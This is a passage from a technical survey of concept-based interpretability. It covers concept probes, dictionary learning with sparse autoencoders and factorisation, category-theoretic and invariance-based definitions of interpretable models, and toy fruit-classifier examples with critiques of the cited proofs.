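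Linear separability can also be too easy to achieve. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested 148 concepts in a late layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, using 50 pictures with each concept and 50 without it. The layer has far more activations than there were pictures, and a flat boundary separated the training examples perfectly for every concept. These boundaries classified new pictures correctly 81% of the time on average.

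The researchers then collected pictures that a classifier had wrongly labelled as showing its concept, such as horseless pictures labelled "horse". They trained a second classifier with these mistakes as its positive examples. It never received a picture of a horse, yet classifiers trained this way detected their concepts with 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The two sets of vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Much of what a "horse" vector detects may therefore be things that tend to appear near horses. A kernel classifier has the same problem because it can learn the same correlations.

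### Discovering concepts by factorising activations

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods for discovering concepts solve one problem, known as dictionary learning. Let A be a matrix with one row of activations per image. The methods look for two smaller matrices whose product approximates it:

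A ≈ UVᵀ.

Each column of V is a concept direction, and V is the dictionary. Each row of U holds the coefficients for one image, which give the amount of each concept in that image. All the methods minimise the squared error ‖A − UVᵀ‖² and differ only in their constraints.

| Method | Constraint | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | every image has exactly one concept |
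| Principal components | VᵀV = I | directions are perpendicular, and coefficients can be negative |
| Non-negative factorisation | U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0 | concepts can only add to each other |
| Sparse autoencoder | U = ψ(A), with at most K non-zero coefficients per image | a trained network ψ computes the coefficients |

To illustrate the difference, suppose an analyst wants to extract two concepts from a layer with three activations, using photographs of a watermelon, a strawberry and an apple.

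| Photograph | Activations | Non-negative factorisation | Principal components | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermelon | (2, 1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1.73, 1.41 | 1, 0 |
| Strawberry | (0, 1, 2) | 0, 1 | 1.73, −1.41 | 0, 1 |
| Apple | (2, 2, 2) | 1, 1 | 3.46, 0 | 1, 0 |

Non-negative factorisation finds the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The apple's vector, (2, 2, 2), is their sum, so the apple contains one unit of each concept. The analyst might call the two concepts "round" and "small".

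Principal component analysis, done here without subtracting the mean, also reproduces the matrix exactly, using the directions (1, 1, 1)/√3 and (1, 0, −1)/√2. The first direction measures overall activity, and the second measures something like "round rather than small". The apple scores zero on the second direction, although it is both round and small.

Under k-means, the apple must share a cluster with one of the other fruits. If it is grouped with the watermelon, their average (2, 1.5, 1) represents both, and the squared error is 2.5.

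A sparse autoencoder could find the same two directions as the non-negative factorisation. Its encoder would halve the first and third activations to get the coefficients. If K were 1, the autoencoder would have to drop one of the apple's two concepts. In practice, sparse autoencoders usually have more concepts than the layer has activations, and only a few concepts are active for any one image.

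Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on 16,000 images from each of ten classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their results for ResNet-50 show the same trade-off. The instability score measures how much the directions changed when the researchers extracted them from different subsets of the images.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of coefficients that are zero | Instability |
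|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

They chose non-negative factorisation as the best compromise and cited earlier studies in which people found its concepts easier to interpret. The scores in the table do not measure whether a concept means anything to a person.

A concept can help reconstruct the activations without affecting the prediction. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass, which may be prominent in a network's activations for a photograph of a St Bernard but irrelevant to recognising the dog. To find which concepts affect the prediction, they treat the coefficients as the input to the rest of the network, so that the output is g(uVᵀ) for an image with coefficients u. Any method that measures the importance of pixels can then measure the importance of concepts.

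The simplest such measure is the derivative of the output with respect to one coefficient. By the chain rule, it equals ∇g(z)·vᵢ, the same directional derivative that TCAV uses. Another measure, occlusion, is how much the output changes when the coefficient is set to 0.

Suppose the network computes a class score as a weighted sum of the three activations, with weights 1, 1 and −1. The apple's score is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, of which "round" contributes 3 and "small" contributes −1. Occlusion measures how much a concept contributed to the score for this image, so removing "small" from the watermelon changes nothing, because its coefficient is already 0. The derivative is still −1, because it measures how the score would change if more of the concept were present. Fel and colleagues derived seven new measures of concept importance in this way and proved that some are optimal, by certain criteria,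 when the rest of the network is linear.

These measures also apply to single images, which helps explain individual errors. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. The network also labelled an orange "lemon", and the analysis traced the error to the peel texture that the two fruits share.

### One geometry for bottlenecks and dictionaries

Discovered concepts and bottleneck concepts have so far come from separate procedures. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe both with a single object. Given concept directions d₁, …, d_k, the concept cone is the set of all points that they can produce with coefficients of zero or more:

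C = {α₁d₁ + … + α_k d_k : every αᵢ ≥ 0}.

The cone of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) contains the apple's activations (2, 2, 2). It does not contain (1, 0, −1), because reaching that point requires subtracting half the second direction from half the first. A dictionary can recover a concept found by another method if the concept's direction lies in the dictionary's cone. In this account, a bottleneck selects a cone that suits the task and the concept labels, and a sparse autoencoder selects one that reconstructs the activations well.

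The fit is looser than the paper suggests. The paper includes principal components among the methods with non-negative coefficients, but their coefficients can be negative, as the strawberry's is. Bottlenecks and dictionaries also use directions differently. A bottleneck's directions are classifier weights that detect concepts, and the label predictor receives the resulting scores rather than a sum of directions. A dictionary rebuilds the activations from its directions. In the language models mentioned earlier, the directions that detected concepts were far from the directions in which the activations differed.

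Still, the cone allows a direct comparison between sparse autoencoders and bottlenecks. Sparse autoencoders can learn different dictionaries in different training runs, and Rocchi and colleagues use bottlenecks as a partial reference for judging them. They trained both on the same layers of several image networks, including ResNet-50 and DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images. They measured coverage, which is the share of the bottleneck directions, by squared length, that the autoencoder's cone can reproduce. They also measured predictability (R²), which is how well a linear function of the autoencoder's coefficients predicts the bottleneck's concept scores, with 1 for a perfect prediction. As a control, they used an untrained autoencoder with random directions.

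| Network and images | Coverage: trained | Coverage: random | R²: trained | R²: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The trained autoencoders contain much of the information in the bottleneck's concepts, but their cones miss most of the bottleneck's directions. Random dictionaries have higher coverage than the trained ones because scattered directions span a wider cone, so coverage alone is a poor measure of whether a dictionary is meaningful. These figures are for one type of autoencoder, which keeps only the largest coefficients. Two other types reached a coverage of about 0.73 on the bird images with ResNet-50.

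The two methods could find different concepts even with full coverage. For example, the cone of the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) contains (1, 0), because they add up to a multiple of it, but each is 37 degrees away from it. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also measured how closely individual directions match. Allowing more active concepts per image improved coverage and predictability but made individual directions match less closely. A dictionary with about twice as many concepts as the layer has activations gave the best balance.

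On ImageNet, a vision-language model supplied the concept annotations, so agreement with the reference bottleneck there does not establish agreement with human judgement.

### Choosing a layer, a number and a name

All of these methods require the analyst to choose a layer, and the choice affects which concepts appear. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers detected colours well at every layer, but objects much better in later ones. The direction for a single concept also changes from layer to layer, according to earlier work that Wenkmann and Garreau summarise. Fel and colleagues recommend the last layer before the output, where their scores for concept extraction and importance were best. An analyst who looks only there may miss simpler properties that the network used in earlier layers.

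For discovered concepts, the analyst must also choose how many to look for. With one concept instead of two, the best approximation of the fruit matrix uses the direction (1, 1, 1), which merges "round" and "small" and leaves a squared error of 4. Adding concepts never increases the smallest achievable error, so the error does not indicate when to stop. A larger dictionary may split what a person regards as a single property.

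Naming the concepts is the last step. Fel and colleagues looked at the image regions with the highest coefficients for each concept and chose names such as "lemon wedge shape". An automatic method that Rocchi and colleagues describe picks the closest match from about 20,000 common English words, so it returns a word even when none fits.

Annotated concepts have a name from the start, but the name may not describe what the vector detects. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example pictures of CEOs contained suits. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers often scrutinise discovered directions, which they have to interpret before using, but rarely question directions they named in advance.

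## Interpretability as agreement between the model's reasoning and the user's

A concept's name is useful only if the network and its user apply it to the same things. Some researchers therefore define a model as interpretable to a particular user if that user can translate its variables into familiar terms and then predict what it will do.

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a thermostat whose owner has lost the manual. It has a wheel with eight positions and a display that runs from 0 to 10. With the wheel at 6, the display shows 1 and the room is too hot. The owner guesses that a higher position means more heat and a lower number on the display. They set the wheel to 4 and correctly expect to be comfortable. The owner can interpret the device in terms of heat and comfort without knowing anything about its electronics.

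This definition followed earlier attempts to describe explanations in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine.

### Explanations as objects and arrows

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow leads from A to B and another from B to C, their composition is an arrow from A to C. Grouping a chain of arrows differently does not change its composition, and every object has an arrow to itself that leaves any arrow composed with it unchanged. In the fruit classifier, the objects are the set of photographs, the set of possible concept scores and the set of answers. The encoder E is an arrow from photographs to scores, the label predictor q is an arrow from scores to answers, and their composition q∘E is the bottleneck model.

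In *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (2023), Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues describe any learning system with five objects (inputs, outputs, true labels, parameters and explanations) and two arrows. The first arrow turns an input and the parameters into an output and an explanation. The second turns the true label, the output and the current parameters into new parameters, which feed back into the first. For a network that produces no explanations, the explanation object is a set with a single, empty element.

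One framework defines an explanation as either a set of sentences in a formal vocabulary or an interpretation that gives such sentences a meaning. "Round and small implies apple" is an explanation of the first kind, and its truth table is one of the second. This definition makes it possible to compare explanations by content. A saliency map and a list of feature importances both show which features are relevant, so anyone can convert one into the other if both cover the same features. A study that finds people understand one better than the other has therefore compared two ways of displaying the same kind of explanation.

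Most of the framework renames things researchers could already describe. A post-hoc explainer becomes an arrow whose input includes a trained model's inputs and outputs, and a concept bottleneck becomes a composition of two arrows. Under its definition, an explanation does not have to be true of the model, so "small implies watermelon" qualifies as one. Even with its formal definitions, the paper wrongly lists concept embedding models as post-hoc, when their concepts are part of the network from the start.

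*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) uses similar mathematics to draw decision trees, neural networks and causal models as boxes joined by wires. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues build on that work but point out that a well-formed explanation can still be trivial, for example if it describes a component only as "a mathematical function". They therefore add measures of an explanation's accuracy and length.

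### When explanations of the parts add up

Category theory contributes more to the question of whether explanations of a network's parts combine into an explanation of the whole. Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors*, study explanations that round scores between 0 and 1 to true or false and then state a logical rule. A functor is a map F between categories that preserves composition:

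F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f).

If a method of explanation is a functor, an analyst can explain each layer separately and chain the rules together.

Let δ round numbers to 0 or 1, with 0.5 rounded up. A function f is coherent if rounding its inputs first never changes the rounded output:

δ(f(x)) = δ(f(δ(x))) for every x.

The label predictor in the fruit example, which multiplies two scores, is not coherent. If "round" and "small" both score 0.6, the product is 0.36, which rounds to 0, or "not apple". Rounding the scores first gives 1 × 1 = 1, or "apple", so the rule "round and small means apple" does not match the predictor's output for this photograph. A predictor that outputs the smaller of the two scores would be coherent.

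Fioravanti and colleagues prove that a composition of coherent functions is coherent:

δ∘g∘f∘δ = δ∘g∘δ∘f∘δ = δ∘g∘δ∘f = δ∘g∘f.

The first and last steps use the coherence of g, and the middle step uses that of f. For coherent functions, the explanation method is therefore a functor.

Without coherence, the chained rules can be wrong. Suppose f outputs 0.2 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 otherwise, while g outputs 0 for an input of 0 and 1 for anything larger. The rule for each function turns "false" into "false", so the chained rule does too. But g(f(0)) = g(0.2) = 1, which is "true".

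Fioravanti and colleagues prove that no method of repairing incoherent functions while leaving coherent ones unchanged always preserves composition. Let g be an incoherent function, let a be an input at which the repair changes g's output, and let f always output a. Both f and g∘f are constant, hence coherent, so the repair leaves them unchanged. The repaired composition therefore outputs g(a), but composing the repaired functions gives the altered value. The paper then recovers a functor by defining composition as composition of the repaired functions. The construction is valid, but the resulting rules describe the repaired functions instead of the original network.

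A small experiment used a network trained on the function min(1, x + y) and tested on 1,000 points, mostly from the region where the function is incoherent. The network was 88.4% accurate, but the extracted rules agreed with it on only 67.1% of points for one class and 75.7% for the other. After a repair, both figures rose to 83.8%. The repaired rules use an extra input that marks incoherent points, as in "x or incoherent". That input improves the match, but it does not correspond to any property a user would recognise.

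### Two routes to the same answer

In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability by the agreement between a model and its user. Let u be the function by which the user reasons, and let τ translate the model's terms into the user's. The model f is interpretable to this user through τ if

τ(f(x)) = u(τ(x)) for every input x.

They call this condition inference equivariance and draw it as a diagram with two routes from the model's input to the user's conclusion. The diagram commutes if both routes always reach the same conclusion. Suppose a model takes two numbered features and outputs 0 or 1, and a user reads the features as "round" and "small" and an output of 1 as "apple".

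| Route | Input | Intermediate step | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model, then translate | (1, 1) | 1 | apple |
| Translate, then reason | (1, 1) | round and small | apple |

The model can be wrong and still be interpretable. If the photograph shows an orange, both routes still lead to "apple", and the model is interpretable to a user who makes the same mistake.

Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that every function is interpretable to some user through some translation. A "user" whose reasoning exactly copies the network would always qualify. The definition is therefore informative only if something restricts u.

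In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) add such a restriction. They call the ability to predict a model's outputs "essential (but not enough)" and also require the model to belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about. Their example is a model that computes "exactly one of two features is present". Among the four fruits, "exactly one of round and small" picks out the watermelon and the strawberry. A student who can only add up weighted features cannot represent this rule, for the same reason that no straight line could separate the striped animals from the plain ones. A researcher who can also subtract an amount when both features are present can represent it, so the model is interpretable only to the researcher.

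Post-hoc explanations require agreement between the network and the explanation, and between the explanation and the user. The experiment described earlier, in which 465 people predicted a classifier's output on new images, comes close to testing both together on a sample of inputs. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* reports no tests with users.

### From 2¹⁰⁰ rows to 2¹⁰

Checking the condition exhaustively means comparing the model and the user on every possible input. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images of 10 × 10 black or white pixels, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion comparisons per second, the check would take about 40 trillion years. If the output depends only on ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to compare.

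Barbiero and colleagues state two conditions for replacing the large table with the small one. A lossless latent space consists of K variables C, far fewer than the D input features, that keep the information about the output Y:

I(Y;C) ≈ I(Y;X).

The output is conditionally interpretable given C if no other input feature Xⱼ adds anything:

I(Y;Xⱼ|C) = 0 for every j.

Both conditions are weaker than the one the 2026 paper uses, I(Y;X|C) = 0, which here would mean that the concepts are complete for the model's output. Two features can be informative only together. For example, if Y is 1 when exactly one of two random pixels is black, neither pixel alone carries information about Y, but together they determine it. The approximate equality is also too weak for an exact check, because two images with the same concepts can receive different outputs even when little information is lost.

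A concept bottleneck with one score per concept satisfies the stronger condition by construction. But the scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so 1,024 rows cover all cases only if the coherence condition holds, meaning that rounding the scores does not change the answer.

Even the small table is too large for a person to keep in mind. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* cites the classic estimate that people can handle about seven variables at once. A computer can compare 1,024 rows, but someone must first find out what the user would conclude for each one.

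### Concepts as closed pairs

The small table covers only the link from concepts to output. To use it, the user must also mean the same thing by "round" as the model does. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept by matching a set of sentences T with a set of objects M, using two operations:

- β(T) is the set of all objects for which every sentence in T is true.
- γ(M) is the set of all sentences that are true of every object in M.

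The pair (T, M) is a concept if M = β(T) and T = γ(M), so going from sentences to objects and back returns the same sentences. The four fruits from the earlier table, with the sentences "round", "small" and "red", give the following results.

| T | β(T) | γ(β(T)) | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| round | apple, orange, watermelon | round | yes |
| small | apple, orange, strawberry | small | yes |
| red | apple, strawberry | small, red | no |
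| small, red | apple, strawberry | small, red | yes |
| round, small | apple, orange | round, small | yes |

"Red" is not a concept on its own here, because every red fruit in the table is also small. Adding a large red pumpkin would make "red" a concept. Whether a property counts as a concept therefore depends on the objects in the table, which is a drawback for a definition meant to capture what people mean by a word.

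The two operations come from formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory of classification by shared attributes. Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, apply them directly to neurons, with attributes such as "this neuron's activation is above the threshold". They found that choosing the threshold is difficult and depends on the learning problem.

A translation between two vocabularies is sound if it preserves closure on the same set of objects. For an apple, an orange, a watermelon and a strawberry, translating "unit 7 is active" as "round" is sound if the unit is active for every fruit except the strawberry. If someone tests the unit only on apples and oranges, "small" fits as well as "round".

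A user can predict the model's output correctly even when the translation is unsound. The rule "round and small means apple" treats its two concepts alike, so a user who has swapped the names of the two units will still predict every answer correctly. Testing each unit on a watermelon, which is round but not small, would expose the swap. Such mismatches are called reasoning shortcuts, and the available data cannot always rule them out.

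### What the verification theorem establishes

Barbiero and colleagues combine these conditions in their Theorem 1, which states that inference equivariance can be verified in fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if (1) the output is conditionally interpretable given a lossless latent space with K < D and (2) the translation is sound for every concept and for the output.

The proof of the "if" part counts rows, one for each of the 2ᴷ combinations of K yes-or-no concepts, and 2ᴷ < exp(K) < exp(D). The count is correct, but the proof assumes the sound translation and leaves out the work of establishing it. The proof also does not extend to concepts with more values. Ten findings graded on a five-point scale have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations, while exp(10) is about 22,000.

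The "only if" part does not hold up. Its proof assumes that K is at least D and asserts that verification then takes exp(K) steps. But a table of D yes-or-no inputs has 2ᴰ rows, which is fewer than exp(D). By the paper's own counting method, a user could check the entire table within the limit without using any concepts.

Replacing exp(D) with 2ᴰ removes this inconsistency, but the proof has a more basic problem. It assumes that the user must check the whole table. Suppose the user knows that a model's score is a linear function of 100 yes-or-no features, and also reasons linearly about the same features. If the model's function and the user's agree when all features are 0 and when each feature alone is 1, they agree on every input. The user therefore needs 101 comparisons instead of 2¹⁰⁰, even if all 100 features matter. This works when the user can compare scores, because a final yes-or-no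 answer reveals less about the weights.

Some smaller set of concepts always exists, so the theorem could still hold, but only in a trivial sense. The output itself can serve as the single concept. A user who is told "apple" can then predict "apple" but learns nothing about how the model reached that answer.

A user who accepts a small rate of disagreement does not need a small concept space. If the model and the user agree on 3,000 inputs drawn at random from the population, the user can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.1% of it. Barbiero and colleagues allow for partial interpretability, but their theorem concerns complete agreement. It supports only the modest but useful conclusion that a few yes-or-no concepts make an exhaustive check feasible. Knowing the model's form can do the same, and the 2026 paper makes this knowledge one of its four requirements. The group later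 developed these requirements into a broader theory based on symmetries.

### Fixed, generated and stored parameters

The user must also be able to reason about the label predictor's parameters, such as the weight it gives to each concept. Barbiero and colleagues consider three designs, which differ in how much a user can verify before the model is deployed. The table shows how each design could classify an apple and an orange that both count as round and small. A positive score means "apple".

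| Parameters | Apple | Orange | What the user can verify in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 1 and 1, score 2 | 1 and 1, score 2 | the answer for every combination of concepts |
| Weights generated from the input | 1 and 1, score 2 | −1 and −1, score −2 | the form of the calculation, but not the weights for new inputs |
| Rule selected from a memory | "round and small" is true | "neither round nor small" is false | properties that hold for every stored rule |

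With fixed weights, the user can inspect the whole predictor once, but the predictor must give both fruits the same answer because the two concepts do not distinguish them.

Generating the weights for each input removes this limit. One network produces both the concepts and the weights, and a simple model uses them to calculate the answer. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* gives the example of a self-driving car that assigns "ambulance" a weight of 2 when deciding whether to brake. The paper compares this approach to a thermostat with 365 knobs, where only one knob works each day and a light shows which one. At any moment, this is easier to use than a thermostat with 100 knobs that may all matter.

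Each calculation is then easy to follow, but the user does not know which weights the network will produce for a new photograph. The weights can also carry information that the concepts lack, as they do for the orange in the table. The output is still conditionally interpretable given the concepts and the weights together, but the network that generates the weights remains opaque.

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learns a finite rulebook, in which each rule marks every concept as required, forbidden or irrelevant. A neural network selects one rule for each input, and the model applies it to the predicted concepts. Before deployment, a user can check whether a property holds for every rule the network could select. If the only rules for "apple" are "round and small" and "round and red", the model can never output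 "apple" when it has classified the fruit as not round. This guarantee covers only the predicted concepts, so it does not help if the encoder mistakes a strawberry for something round. Experts can also add or edit rules.

Even with a finite rulebook, the selector can make the decision itself. Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough to reproduce any yes-or-no classifier, whatever the concepts are: one that is always true, one that requires every concept and one that forbids every concept. To output "apple", the selector picks the first rule. To reject an orange that is round and small, it picks "neither round nor small", which is false for this orange and so gives the right answer.

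Debot and colleagues acknowledge that the selector would then stand in for the label. To prevent this, they train the rules to resemble the typical concept values of the inputs they are applied to. They do this only for positive examples, because a rule must be false to produce a negative answer. A user can therefore expect a meaningful rule when the model outputs "apple", but not necessarily when it outputs "not an apple" for an orange.

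## Interpretability as invariance: the Standard Interpretable Model

An engineer who wants a model to agree with its user needs to know how to build one and how to measure how far an existing model falls short. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues try to derive both from three premises about the user. These premises replace the four requirements they set out earlier in 2026.

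A symmetry, or invariance, is something that stays the same under a transformation. Suppose a user wants an output that does not depend on the order of two input numbers. The invariance is f(2, 3) = f(3, 2), and the difference between the two outputs measures how badly a model violates it. An engineer can add this difference to the training loss as a penalty, or build a model that adds the numbers first and so cannot violate the invariance.

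The theory applies the same steps to a user who has a fixed vocabulary, a meaning for each word and limited time to compute.

| Premise | Invariance | Measure of violation | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and the user mean the same by a concept | a change that raises the user's score raises the model's | pairs of objects that the model ranks differently | concept scores fitted to ranked examples |
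| Predictions depend only on shared concepts | a change that leaves every concept alone leaves the output alone | output gradients outside the span of the concept gradients | a concept bottleneck |
| The user can reason from the concepts to the output | a transformation such as averaging leaves the function unchanged | for averaging, the second derivative | a family of functions, such as linear ones |

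Different premises would lead to a different theory, much as different postulates lead to a different geometry. Barbiero and colleagues hold that, once the premises are fixed, a model's interpretability is a formal property that researchers can check without a user study.

### Concept scores that move in the user's direction

Let c(z) be the user's score for a concept such as "round" and ĉ(z) the model's score, where z is an input or a latent representation. Let T be a transformation that makes every object rounder in the user's judgement, so c(T(z)) > c(z) for every z. The first invariance requires the model's score to rise as well:

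ĉ(T(z)) = ρ(ĉ(z)), where ρ(s) > s for every score s.

The condition requires T to raise the score for every z, but no transformation can raise the score of an orange that already has the highest possible score for "round". When any object reaches the maximum, no T meets the condition, so every model satisfies the requirement, including one with random scores. This is always the case for a finite set of objects, and it also happens for yes-or-no concepts. The paper's appendix describes transformations that move an object from "no" to "yes", but these do not meet the main definition, because they cannot raise the score of an object that is already a "yes".

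The constraint that Barbiero and colleagues derive avoids the problem by comparing pairs of objects. Whenever the user scores z′ above z, the model must do so too:

if c(z′) > c(z), then γ(ĉ(z′) − ĉ(z)) = 0.

The function γ is 0 for positive differences and positive otherwise, so it penalises a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order. A perfectly round orange now appears only as the higher member of a pair, so no fruit has to be rounder than it. The paper presents the constraint as equivalent to the invariance, but its proof covers only the pairwise form. The invariance is also stricter because ρ depends only on the score, so two fruits with the same model score would also need equal scores after the transformation.

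The pairwise constraint concerns the order of the scores and ignores their size. Here are two models' scores for "round".

| | Strawberry | Apple | Orange | Mean absolute error | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | | |
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0 of 3 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 1 of 3 |

Model B is much closer to the user's numbers, but only model A satisfies the constraint. Barbiero and colleagues found the same conflict in a small experiment. A network trained to match human-assigned scores had the lowest error of three models but ordered the most pairs wrongly. They conclude that average error is the wrong measure of shared meaning. Correct order may not be enough either, because model A gives the orange 0.4, which a user who takes 0.5 as the boundary would read as "not round".

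To build the order into a model, the theory looks for a direction θ in the latent space such that the score ĉ(z) = θ·z rises by 1 from the lower to the higher object of each pair. Suppose the strawberry is at (1, 0), the apple at (2, 1) and the orange at (2, 3). The step from strawberry to apple is (1, 1) and the step from apple to orange is (0, 2). The direction θ = (0.5, 0.5) raises the score by 1 in both steps, giving 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. In general, if the rows of a matrix D are these steps, the solution is

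θ = Dᵀ(DDᵀ + εI)⁻¹**1**,

where ε is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable and **1** is a column of ones.

This guarantee covers only the training pairs, and its proof assumes that their steps are linearly independent. The step from strawberry to orange, (1, 3), is the sum of the other two, so the score must rise by 2 there and cannot also rise by 1. The same conflict arises whenever a user ranks three objects and the engineer includes all three pairs. Including only pairs of neighbours in the ranking avoids the conflict, and the order of the remaining pairs follows by addition. The guarantee still does not extend to new objects. For example, a watermelon at (4, −3) would score 0.5, the same as the strawberry, regardless of how round it is.

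Barbiero and colleagues compare more than fifty methods and conclude that none of them, including their own, builds this first invariance into the architecture. Existing methods instead assume it, encourage it in the loss, or repair it after training. They consider it an open question how to guarantee the invariance efficiently in large models.

### Outputs that change only when concepts change

Turning a photograph of an apple upside down makes the apple neither more nor less round. If "round" is the only concept, a classifier should give both photographs the same answer. The second invariance extends this to every transformation T near z that leaves all the concept scores unchanged:

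if ĉ(T(z)) = ĉ(z), then f(T(z)) = f(z).

We cannot list all such transformations, but we can test the condition using gradients. A small step d away from z changes concept i by about ∇ĉᵢ·d and the output by about ∇f·d. The steps that change no concept are those perpendicular to every concept gradient. The output must not change along these steps, so ∇f must be perpendicular to all of them. The only vectors with this property are weighted sums of the concept gradients, so the invariance requires ∇f to lie in the span of ∇ĉ₁, …, ∇ĉ_k.

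To measure a violation, take a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the concept gradients and make them the columns of a matrix Q_c. Do the same for the gradients of the outputs to get Q_f, with r columns. Projecting one column of Q_f onto the concept span gives a vector whose squared length is 1 if the column lies inside the span and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. Adding up these squared lengths gives ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖², the sum of the squared entries of the matrix Q_cᵀQ_f, and the violation is

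1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² / r.

It runs from 0, when the concepts account for every direction in which the output can change, to 1, when they account for none.

With one concept and one output, the formula reduces to 1 − cos²α, where α is the angle between their gradients. Suppose z has two coordinates and the score for "round" is ĉ(z) = z₁ + z₂, which has gradient (1, 1) everywhere.

| Output f(z) | Point | Gradient of f | cos²α | Violation |
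|---|---|---|---|---|
| (z₁ + z₂)² | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | 1 | 0 |
| z₁² + z₂² | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| z₁² + z₂² | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z₁ − z₂ | any | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |

The first output is a function of the concept score, so its violation is 0 at every point where its gradient is not zero. A concept bottleneck guarantees this for any number of concepts. If f(z) = q(ĉ(z)), the chain rule gives

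∇f = (∂q/∂ĉ₁)∇ĉ₁ + … + (∂q/∂ĉ_k)∇ĉ_k,

which is a weighted sum of the concept gradients. The design from 2020 thus reappears as the consequence of a premise, and the measure makes it possible to test networks that have no such layer.

### What a gradient test at one point can establish

A violation is good evidence that the output depends on something besides the concepts. If the concept gradients are linearly independent at the point of violation, some path from that point changes the output while keeping every concept score fixed.

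Passing the test at one point does not show that the concept score determines the output. For example, the output z₁² + z₂² passes at (1, 1), where it equals 2. At (2, 0) the concept score is the same, but the output is 4.

Testing many points would expose this case but would miss others. Suppose z is a single number, the concept score is z² and the output is z. Both gradients point along the same line everywhere except at z = 0, where the concept gradient vanishes, so a test on randomly chosen points will almost certainly find no violation. But z = 1 and z = −1 have the same concept score and opposite outputs. The test misses this because no path between them keeps the score fixed, and gradients only show whether the output changes along such paths.

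A model can also pass trivially once it has as many independent concept gradients as z has dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, two concept gradients that point along different lines span the whole plane, so every possible output passes.

The test also ignores the length of the gradients, so an output that depends on the third decimal place of a concept score passes as easily as one that depends on whether the score is high or low. The test is undefined where the output is flat. A final yes-or-no answer is flat almost everywhere, so researchers have to apply the test to the underlying scores instead.

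### Functions that the user can handle

The third premise concerns the step from concepts to output. It is hard to list every function that a person can reason about, so the theory describes a class of functions by the transformations that leave its members unchanged. For example, flipping the sign of the input c leaves the functions c² and |c| unchanged, but not c itself.

For a user who reasons in linear terms, the transformation replaces the function's value at c by the average of its values on either side. The invariance is

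½(f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)) = f(c) for every c and δ.

A straight line satisfies this, because it rises as much on one side as it falls on the other. For c² the average is c² + δ², which is too high by δ².

Only straight lines qualify, as an example with f(0) = 2 and f(1) = 5 shows. The value at a midpoint must be the average of the values at the endpoints, so f(0.5) = 3.5 and f(0.25) = 2.75. Since 1 is halfway between 0 and 2, f(2) must be 8. Repeating these steps fixes f at points arbitrarily close together, all on the line 2 + 3c. If f is continuous, it must be that line.

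Checking every δ is impossible in practice. For small δ, the average differs from f(c) by about ½f″(c)δ², so it is enough to require

f″(c) = 0 for every c.

The size of f″ measures how far f violates the condition f″ = 0, and the solutions θ₁c + θ₀ give the architecture. With several concepts, all second derivatives must be zero, including the mixed ones, and the solutions are weighted sums.

The label predictor from the earlier fruit example, which multiplies the scores for "round" and "small", fails this test because the product is linear in each concept separately but not in both together. At (0.5, 0.5) it outputs 0.25. Moving both scores up by 0.1 gives 0.36 and moving both down by 0.1 gives 0.16, so the average is 0.26 rather than 0.25.

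The third invariance on its own allows the slope and the intercept to depend on features outside the concepts. If colour is not a concept, the model can use one line for red apples and another for green ones. The earlier design, where a network generates new weights for each input, allows the same thing. The second invariance rules this out, so a model that satisfies both must use fixed weights.

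Combining the three architectures for a user who reasons linearly makes the concept scores linear in z and the output linear in the scores, so the output is linear in z. Any nonlinearity must therefore come from the network that computes z, which the theory does not constrain.

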